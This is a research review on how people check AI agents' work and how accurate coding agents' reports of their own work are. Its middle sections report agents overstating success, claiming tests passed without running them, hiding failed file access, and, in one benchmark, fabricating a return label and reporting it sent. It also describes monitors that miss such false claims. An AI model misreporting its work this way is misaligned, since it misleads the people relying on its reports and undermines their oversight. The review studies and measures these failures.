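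Once people stop checking, they learn little more about the agent. If they count every unchecked report as clean, their estimate of its error rate falls to about 1% after a hundred reports, even though they checked only fifteen. *PA-User* (2026), a computer model of how people trust and verify AI-generated text, gives unverified items less weight than verified ones, because someone who doesn't check notices only obvious failures. This weighting slows the growth of unearned trust but doesn't prevent it.

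When serious errors are rare, a developer may stop checking too soon because they haven't seen one. Suppose one report in a thousand hides a fault that sends wrong invoices to every customer and takes 20,000 minutes to put right. A check that finds half of such faults saves ten minutes on average and takes six, so the developer should check every report. But the chance that any of the first fifteen reports contains the fault is only 1.5%, so the developer will probably have seen only small errors or none. If they set *L* to the 200 minutes lost to a typical error, they will stop after fifteen clean reports. With *L* at 20,000 minutes, the same rule would keep them checking until the 1,665th clean report.

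A worker needs many clean checks to justify stopping. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, assuming the checks miss nothing. After only 15 clean checks, also assuming they miss nothing, the worker can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 18%.

Underestimating a machine's error rate can waste more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who believes it is ten times its true value loses only about seven minutes. Lijo also tested the effect of underestimation on an AI reviewer that compared figures in drafts with company filings. When Lijo understated the drafts' error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures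 in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate. Because the reviewer was a model following explicit costs, this result illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence about people.

The simple rule also leaves out what people learn from a check about later reports. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often people should confirm the steps of an agent's task. It argues that as agents improve, checking becomes less useful for catching frequent errors and more useful for keeping trust accurate. This is a reason to check occasionally even when the rule no longer favours checking. If the developer opened the log for every tenth report, checking would take an average of 36 seconds per report, and they would have some chance of noticing that the agent had become worse.

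### Which explanation fits the evidence?

People are more likely to check a machine's answer when checking is easier or more rewarding. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not change how often people accepted wrong answers on easy mazes, but it made them accept fewer on hard mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow, and when a correct answer paid more.

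A fixed limit on attention would not easily explain why money made people more careful. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice, though they allow that people may weigh the pros and cons subconsciously. But people can check more when it matters more and still check far too little. Participants in a maze task also know what a correct answer is worth, while a developer has to guess how much harm a false report would do.

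*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closer to testing whether people check the right amount. It calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so a good record gave people no reason to monitor it differently. In data from earlier experiments, people with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, according to the model. This favours the attention account, at least for this kind of task.

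People miss a target, such as immature cells in images of blood, more often when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect. This evidence is harder to interpret because the misses could come from inattention or from a sensible reviewer's threshold β, which also rises as errors become rarer unless the rare errors are much more harmful. A second reviewer may not catch what the first one misses, because people who see the same low rate of errors tend to miss the same ones.

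Workload fits either explanation. A busy developer has less attention to spare, but also gives up more by spending six minutes on a check. If those minutes displace work worth twelve minutes, then under the rule the developer should stop checking after seven clean reports instead of fifteen. Fatigue is harder to describe as a choice. *PA-User* represents it as a limited supply of effort that each check depletes and that partly recovers between sessions. When the supply is too low, the simulated user cannot check at all, however much is at stake. This is an assumption of the model, though Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance suggests that something similar is true of people.

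Studies of generative AI have begun to show similar patterns. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues found that people with more confidence in generative AI put less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities kept up their scrutiny (cited in Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*). This is a correlation, and both explanations predict it.

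Dissanayake and colleagues' laboratory study of programming with an agent is harder to reconcile with the idea that people check rationally. Participants were often highly confident after missing a silent defect, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct their confidence. Someone following the rule would raise *p* after learning that they had missed an error and keep it raised, but in this study even a visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly.

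The results suggest that people weigh whether checking is worth the effort, but with poor estimates of how often the machine is wrong and how many errors they miss. Inattention is also part of the explanation, since the students in the flight simulation made errors even though the gauges were in front of them and they knew the gauges were always right.

### What brings checking back, and at what cost

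One remedy is to make people think before they can continue, an interruption that designers call a *cognitive forcing function*. For example, an interface can make the user wait before it shows the AI's explanation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs and found that they reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the same designs made people rely less on the AI when it was right, so some of the improvement may have come from greater suspicion of the AI rather than better judgement.

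A gentler method is to leave out part of the explanation so that the user has to complete it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) compared partial explanations with full ones and with none. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but results varied with task difficulty and with how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The people most inclined to skip the check might therefore benefit least.

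Agents' work is longer and less uniform than these tasks, and the evidence about it is weaker. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and planted errors in three. Before judging the draft, participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, questions about what would happen if a step changed, both sets, or neither. The group asked only about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the group asked only about changed steps accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that answered no questions. Participants nevertheless found the questions about changed steps more helpful, so their opinion was a poor guide to what worked.

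A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the unadjusted results. The odds of a correct judgement were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with no questions. All four groups appear in exactly the reverse order, and the faulty drafts switch from harder to judge to easier. The analysis may have counted correct answers as incorrect, which would explain the reversal and mean that it supports the assumption questions. As published, however, the experiment gives no clear answer.

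It is also unclear how long these effects last. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested forcing functions within single sessions. Checking declines over weeks or months, and in that time people may learn to click through the interruptions too.

Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue in *Keeping Agents Honest* that an agent can also motivate people to verify its answer by expressing doubt with phrases such as "I'm not sure". They found positive effects on the user's experience in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. People who checked by reading the agent's explanation found the process smoother, but reported less trust and reliance than people who went to the information's sources. These results describe how people felt and what they relied on, so they do not establish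 that anyone caught more errors.

A cue of uncertainty raises *p* for one particular report, which is what Lee and See mean by good resolution. It can do this only if the agent expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. If every report carries a warning, the developer can't use the warnings to decide which report to open, and an agent that writes "All tests pass" without having run them gives no cue at all.

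The remaining options change the other terms of the rule. Employers can make a missed error matter more to the person who checks, and some experiments have found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their decisions. Designers can also make checking quicker. In Lijo's model, quicker checking lets fewer errors through, while a more accurate machine mostly saves time. Suppose a link from "All tests pass" to the log entry for the test run cut the check from six minutes to one without making it less likely to find an error. The developer would then have reason to keep checking until the 98th clean report.

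## How accurate are the reports that agents write about their own work?

Whether a report is worth checking depends partly on *p*, the chance that it is wrong. Researchers have begun to estimate *p* by comparing agents' reports with their logs. In one sample of coding sessions, 37% of the reports were false, usually because they overstated what the agent had achieved. At that rate, a developer whose checks catch only a quarter of false reports has an even chance of finding nothing wrong in seven checks. The developer in the earlier example stopped after seven. The rate of false reports varies widely between models and tasks.

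### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while using coding agents on their own projects. They measured *omission*, the share of the agent's actions that its report does not refer to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim in the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log, reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions.

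Leaving out an action does not make a report false. "I corrected the rounding" can be true and useful without a list of the thirty files the agent read first. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions would be scored as leaving out at least 55 of them, or 0.93. The median score was 0.949, so the score mostly reflects how short reports are. It also counts leaving out a folder deletion the same as leaving out the opening of a file.

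The researchers then gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored each list by F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of real actions that the list included. A perfect list scores 1, and the average was 0.202. Length limits this score too, because a list of four actions, all correct, from a log of 59 would score only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or about 0.13. A low score therefore does not mean that the report misled the model.

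A sparse report is also a weak warning sign. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

The finding about plans is more worrying. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of action types and calculated

drift = (share of the report's steps that appear in order in the plan) − (share that appear in order in the log)

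Suppose the agent plans to read the invoice code, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits it, then reports doing all three. The plan contains all three reported steps and the log contains two, so drift is 1 − 2/3, or one third.

Across 2,327 sessions, reports did not generally resemble the agent's plan more than the log of its actions (the median drift toward the plan was zero). But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. A report that matches the plan is therefore least reassuring when the agent has changed course, which is when the developer most needs to know what it did.

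Part of this correlation may come from how the measures work. A log with few kinds of action will tend to include fewer of the actions in the plan and the report, which raises both the measured departure and the measured drift. The action types are also broad. A text search and a test run both count as running a command if the agent starts them from the command line, so this method would miss the mismatch in the real "All tests pass" session.

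Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims by asking a language model whether the log supported each claim. They judged 99 of the claims by hand, without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it on only 56%. The model found support for 67% of these claims, compared with 36% in the hand check. The researchers reported the model's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, but drew no conclusions from it.

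### How often reports are false, and in what way

Yang and colleagues used human judgement instead. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, took one report from each where they could, and kept 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and log, and another verified the results. They found at least one unfaithful (false or unsupported) claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. They could not settle some claims because the evidence was missing, so the true share could be higher.

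Yang and colleagues used a separate sample of 339 claims to find out what kinds of claims agents get wrong. In each case, a user had disputed the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported that all changes for a new drop-down menu were in place, but some controls on the page were still text boxes. |
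| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for missing sound without ruling out the others. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new fix as live and healthy, but the health check described the previous version. |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit more than one category. Overstated success may be less common among all false claims than these shares suggest, because users are more likely to notice a feature that still doesn't work than a wrong count.

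Agents that made false claims had often done real work too. In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code to the wrong repository and reported "Done". A developer who checked the log to see whether the tests had run would have found that they had, and could have missed the error.

After a user objected, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns (median 3). The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes (median 5.6), excluding the time users spent reading and replying. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions.

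Many false claims therefore take fairly little time to correct, so even a rate of 37% does not justify checking every report. By the rule in the previous section, a six-minute check that finds half of all errors is worthwhile at this rate only if each error found saves more than about 32 minutes. Catching a wrong count of to-do items won't save that much time, but catching a false claim that the invoices are ready to send might.

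### Are reports becoming less accurate?

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 problems that led a developer to correct the agent or object. Of these problems, 22.58% involved an inaccurate report by the agent. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user turn fell, but the share involving inaccurate reports rose.

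Because problems became less frequent overall, inaccurate reports could make up a growing share of them without becoming more frequent. In a hypothetical example, if problems fell from 10 to 6 per 100 turns while the share rose from 20% to 25%, inaccurate reports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 turns. When Tang and colleagues examined code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the rise in share was not statistically significant in either group. Part of the rise may come from a change in how people use agents, since command-line sessions became more common over the period and inaccurate reports make up a larger share of the problems in them.

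Yang and colleagues cite this trend when they call unfaithful reporting a growing concern, but the trend could appear even if reports were becoming more accurate. Tang and colleagues were also able to count only the inaccuracies that developers noticed and objected to. They suggest that training may reward correct code and finished tasks more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. That could explain why reporting improves more slowly than the code, but they did not test this explanation.

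These studies are not independent, because they share data. Two of them used only sessions from SWE-chat, which also supplied more than a quarter of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' study. Tang and colleagues' list of inaccurate reports was in turn the starting point for the 339 disputed claims in Yang and colleagues' study. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Code, and the developers in all the studies had made their sessions public. Developers at companies with private code may see different rates.

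### Can software find the false claims?

Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker, FaithDetector, which uses the language model GPT-6 Astra. Given a report and the record of the work that preceded it, FaithDetector picks out the claims that the record could confirm or contradict. It compares each claim with the record, labels it faithful or unfaithful, and quotes its evidence. Its instructions draw on the categories in the table above, so it looks for problems such as claims of more success than the work achieved.

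For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06%, and the simple question scored 80.42%.

According to counts derived from the published figures, the annotators labelled 484 claims unfaithful and 1,872 faithful, so about one in five was unfaithful.

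| | Unfaithful claims caught | Catch rate | Faithful claims flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 | 87% | 42 of 1,872 | 2.2% |
| Simple question | 289 of 484 | 60% | 78 of 1,872 | 4.2% |

FaithDetector caught more unfaithful claims than the simple question did and raised fewer false alarms, so it was better at telling faithful claims from unfaithful ones. Its sensitivity, *d′*, was about 3.1, compared with 2.0 for the simple question. But the two methods differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot show whether the categories caused the improvement. The same team devised the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, which may have made it easier for the detector to match the labels.

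Other automatic judges have done much worse. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether language models could recognise when an agent had wrongly reported finishing a task. On one benchmark, no pairing of five models and five prompts scored above 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. On another, the judges treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. These results, together with the lenient model in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, suggest that developers should not assume a second AI system will catch the first one's mistakes.

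### Reporting success after failure

Benchmarks make it easier to compare models, because a program can check whether the agent completed the task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran the grading program of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They counted the failed runs in which the agent had claimed success. The table gives the results for 64 tasks. The shares in the last column are calculated from their counts, assuming that the agent also claimed success in every run that passed. If it sometimes didn't, the shares would be higher.

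| Model | Passed | Failed | Failed but claimed success | Share of failures | Share of success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 34 | 16 | 47% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 24 | 14 | 58% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 51 | 32 | 63% | 71% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 | 35 | 11 | 31% | 28% |

The last column matters most to someone who has just read "All tests pass". It depends on both how often the agent fails and how honestly it reports failure. Fable 5.1 claimed success in almost as large a share of its failures as GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it failed less than half as often, so far fewer of its success claims were false. A model's reports will therefore be more reliable on easy tasks than on hard ones, even if it is equally honest about failure on both.

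The newer Opus and GPT Sol models made fewer false claims than the versions they replaced, although for Opus the samples are too small to rule out chance. The runs came from a public leaderboard, where each entrant chose its own software and settings, so some of the differences may come from those choices rather than from the models.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measures, the 37% figure, the four categories and the results for FaithDetector all concern coding. The two researchers considered two other collections of agent sessions, but one had no text written by the agents and they did not process the other in time. In the benchmarks, agents also falsely claimed success in other kinds of work. Sediqin and colleagues also examined 97 professional tasks from fields such as medicine and finance, and the number of confirmed false claims ranged from 4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 55 for the older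 Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, three configurations claimed success in 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed attempts.

### Error, overclaiming and deception

A false report can be a plain error, as when an agent miscounts the items on a list. It can be *overclaiming*, which means asserting more than the evidence supports, as when an agent writes "All tests pass" without running the tests. Or it can be *deception*, in which the agent has evidence that its claim is false and misleads the user anyway. A stricter definition of deception also requires that the agent aim to mislead.

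A log can show that a claim is false or unsupported. If it records when each result arrived, it can also show that the agent had received contrary evidence before writing the report. It cannot show why the agent made the claim. Sediqin and colleagues call a confirmed false claim a "lie", but say that their test does not show the agent knew the claim was false.

Agents overstate the work they have done even when nothing obstructs them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents ordinary file-review tasks and found overclaiming across providers and capability levels. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted. An agent's unsupported claim to have reviewed everything is therefore also a reason to doubt its findings.

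*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for deception in everyday tasks such as shopping and email. The tasks put the agent under pressure, for example with a broken file or a conflicting order from someone in authority, but always left it an honest option. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label but could not read the attachment. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own "return label" file, emailed it and reported that it had sent the label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task.

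An AI judge compared each report with what the agent had observed by that point. Among the runs it could classify, it found deception in none of the 472 for Claude Opus 5 and in 24.84% of those for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For most models, the most common type was falsification, which Zhang and colleagues define as an explicit claim that the record contradicts. Unlike their definitions of concealment and evasive wording, this one does not require the agent to have already seen the problem, so some falsifications could be careless errors.

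Such rates also depend heavily on the test. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was deceptive in 58% of long tasks without added inducement, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1.5%. *AgentDecept* found the reverse order, with 0% for Opus 5 and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer therefore can't use a model's score on either benchmark as the value of *p* for their own work.

Xu and colleagues found less deception in coding (37% on average, with added inducements) than in other tasks that used tools (51%) or in long tasks (87%) under the same conditions. They suggest this is because coding tasks come with tests that can expose a false claim. If so, reports on work harder to test may be less accurate than the coding studies indicate.

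An agent may also mislead unintentionally. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models, all now outdated, on tasks with broken tools or missing files. When an agent could not open the file it needed, it failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases on average. Guo and colleagues argue that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents treat error messages as minor setbacks.

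Their further tests on three of the models support this explanation. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to admit failure. When the researchers removed that requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for the other two. Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems also helped, but they still left between a quarter and a half of failures unreported.

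## Do people catch the errors in an agent's finished work?

A false or incomplete report does less harm if the person who receives the work finds the errors in it. In the most detailed experiment on this question, people programming with an agent fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults in its code. They nearly always checked the code in some way, but when they missed a fault, it was usually because none of their checks could have exposed it.

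### An experiment with hidden faults

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. For each task, participants asked a coding agent to write one function, a self-contained piece of a program, to a written list of requirements. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could then read the code, edit it, run it on examples or question the agent about it. Before handing the work over, they had to run automatic checks and get a pass. They could not see what the checks tested, and the researchers had told them that a pass did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

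The researchers controlled what the agent delivered. Two of the six tasks had correct code. Two had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the less obvious requirements. The other two had a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had performed, and then did three more.

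Even when the code was faulty, the checks reported as passing really had passed, so the participants had to find errors despite a true report. In the invoicing example, by contrast, the statement "All tests pass" was false. A developer can check that claim by searching the log for a test run, but no log entry shows that a function mishandles refunds.

The researchers distinguish perceived, behavioural and effective oversight, and they measured all three. For perceived oversight, participants rated their confidence in the code and how thoroughly they had checked it, from 1 to 5, after each task. Behavioural oversight included reading the code, returning to the requirements and running the function on their own examples. Effective oversight is a stricter measure than a catch rate, because a person can find a fault and fail to repair it.

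### Where the checks went wrong

One participant did nothing in their last silent-defect task, which left 71 to analyse. The table shows how many reached each stage on the usual route to a repair.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant completed the task | 71 |
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
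| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total fixed to 28 (39%). Of the 43 that remained, only six had received no extra check. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they saw evidence that revealed the defect but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

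The billing task shows why a generic check so often fails. The function had to work out each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. It should have ignored cancelled charges and subtracted refunds, but the faulty version ignored both. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
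| Charge of 50, and a cancelled charge of 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Charge of 50, and a refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

Only the last test exposes the defect. The test with a cancelled charge is sensible, and a participant who ran it would have had some reason to feel reassured. Participants had to ask what could go wrong with refunds to think of the refund test, and they had to know that the answer should be zero to interpret it. Someone who asks the agent to check its own code leaves this reasoning to the agent.

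Billing was the easiest of the six tasks, and participants fixed the fault in 9 of 12 attempts. They succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts at the hardest task, a function that had to merge overlapping class times in the same room. The faulty version also merged back-to-back classes, such as 9 to 10 and 10 to 11. It gives the right answer when tested with two clearly overlapping classes, and the fault appears only in a test where one class starts exactly when another ends. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

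### Confidence, time and skill

Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second).

Programmers also misjudge smaller pieces of AI-written code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements about what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If every misjudged correct assertion counts as a false alarm, a catch rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate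 of 26% give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.6, where guessing gives zero. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative than their confidence. In the agent experiment, 16 participants fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings afterwards, when anyone who had found a defect knew that their checking had worked. The ratings also did not help to compare people, since those who generally called themselves thorough did not spend more time or run the code more often than the others.

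Surveys about checking should be read with caution, because people who check AI output can still miss errors. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said that they check AI output, for example against other online sources. They may well do so, but the participants in the programming experiment also checked in 65 of 71 tasks and still left most of the defects in place.

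Records of activity are not much better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would have found more defects. Typing speed, cursor distance, heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the two groups of tasks, and eye movements did not do so reliably. An employer who measured oversight by keyboard and mouse activity could easily reward the wrong people, because participants spent a larger share of the time not typing in the tasks they got right (62% against 43%), perhaps while reading or thinking.

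Participants who rated themselves as more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though these figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that using agents often does not by itself teach people to review the agents' work.

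Radiologists show a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from about 80% to 19.8%.

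### Learning from failure

Participants in the programming experiment fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). About 91% of tasks received some extra check in each round, but in the second round participants seem to have chosen better checks and understood the results better. When they had evidence that revealed the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. After adjustment for task difficulty, only the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, so the evidence that participants chose better checks is weaker.

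Participants may have improved because they saw their results between rounds. One participant, who had expected all three solutions to be right, learned that one had failed, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. But everyone saw their results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Developers rarely get such feedback in ordinary work. A silent defect they miss may surface months later, or someone else may deal with it.

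A visible failure might also put people on their guard. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have been enough to make people relax, which would fit the older research on complacency.

The evidence for such rapid fading is thin, however. The 11 tasks came from only six people, who always met the silent defect last in a round of three, when they may have been tired. The paper's counts are also inconsistent by one. It reports that participants fixed 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, or 14, but the two groups here total 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, the comparison becomes 12 of 24 against 2 of 11, and the difference is no longer statistically significant by Fisher's exact test. Dissanayake and colleagues call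 the result suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

People may also respond to visible errors by using the machine less rather than checking it better. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people create diagrams with an AI system that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Those who saw more errors used it less. But unless people stop using the system altogether, using it less doesn't protect them from the next silent defect.

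### How developers review agents' work in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Few watched an agent while it worked. They mostly reviewed the result afterwards and relied on shortcuts to keep up with the amount of code.

Several developers judged the work by the agent's plan. One said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what the agent did in between. Checking the plan is much quicker than reading code, and a developer who helped write the plan already understands it. But this works only if the agent follows the plan, and agents often abandon some of the steps.

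Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. One argued that if people take full responsibility for the tests, nobody needs to read the code. This argument has some merit, since tests are usually shorter than the program and easier to understand. But somebody still has to think to test charging a member and refunding the same amount. If the agent also writes the tests and the developer reads only the results, nobody may think of that case.

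Another shortcut was to skim the code, the agent's summary or its stated reasons for anything that looked odd. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but is less likely to reveal a defect like the one in the class timetable, where the faulty code differed from the correct code by a single equals sign.

Finally, some developers trusted the agent when they were working with unfamiliar tools, because they felt unable to question it. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." The results for skill suggest that people catch the fewest errors in this situation. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Such agreement helps only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

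Not everyone reviewed this way. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on their knowledge of the code when making decisions. Another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would depend on. These choices roughly fit the rule for worthwhile checks, which predicts more effort where a missed error would do more harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues therefore regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

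The interviews can't show whether the shortcuts are worthwhile, because the developers did not know how many errors they had missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. A plan or a quick skim covers much less of what happened in a forty-minute task than in a two-minute one.

### Does unedited mean unread?

Companies could roughly measure how closely people check a machine's writing by counting how often they change it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students tested an AI shopping assistant for failures such as unsafe advice. One AI agent flagged possible failures in each conversation and another drafted a report. The students could change anything in the drafts before submitting them, but they submitted 150 of the 160 unchanged. When the first agent flagged a failure,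 the students' category for it matched the agent's 96% of the time.

The students may have left the drafts alone because they had read them and agreed with them, so these figures don't necessarily show rubber-stamping. The students had confirmed or dismissed the flagged failures before the agent drafted the report, so the drafts should often have reflected their views. They also seem to have frequently overruled the agent on whether there was a failure at all, even while leaving its category in place. The agent flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, but in the students' final judgement only 51 of the attempts had made the assistant fail.

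The students may also have read the reports shallowly. They had only 12 minutes to find as many failures as they could, and one said that with the AI's help they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Park and colleagues had no independent judgement of which reports were accurate, so we can't tell how many of the 150 needed an edit.

A count of edits can also mislead because it leaves out the drafts that people read and threw away. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the replies an AI system drafted for them, although many of the messages never received any reply. People can also check work in places the records do not cover. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with the company's model Claude. When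 Claude produced something like a document or a program, users were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or question its reasoning (by 3.1 points) within the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that they may have tested the result elsewhere.

Planting errors in finished work can show whether people accept it carefully or carelessly. In the study by Biro and colleagues, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. All but one physician sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics. Even so, 75% of the physicians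 considered the drafts safe.

The doctors also missed errors in drafts that they did edit. They let 65% to 75% of the errors through but left only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so in 20% to 40% of cases they edited the draft and still left the error in. An edit shows that somebody read at least part of the text, but not that they found the error.

### Science, teaching and medical notes

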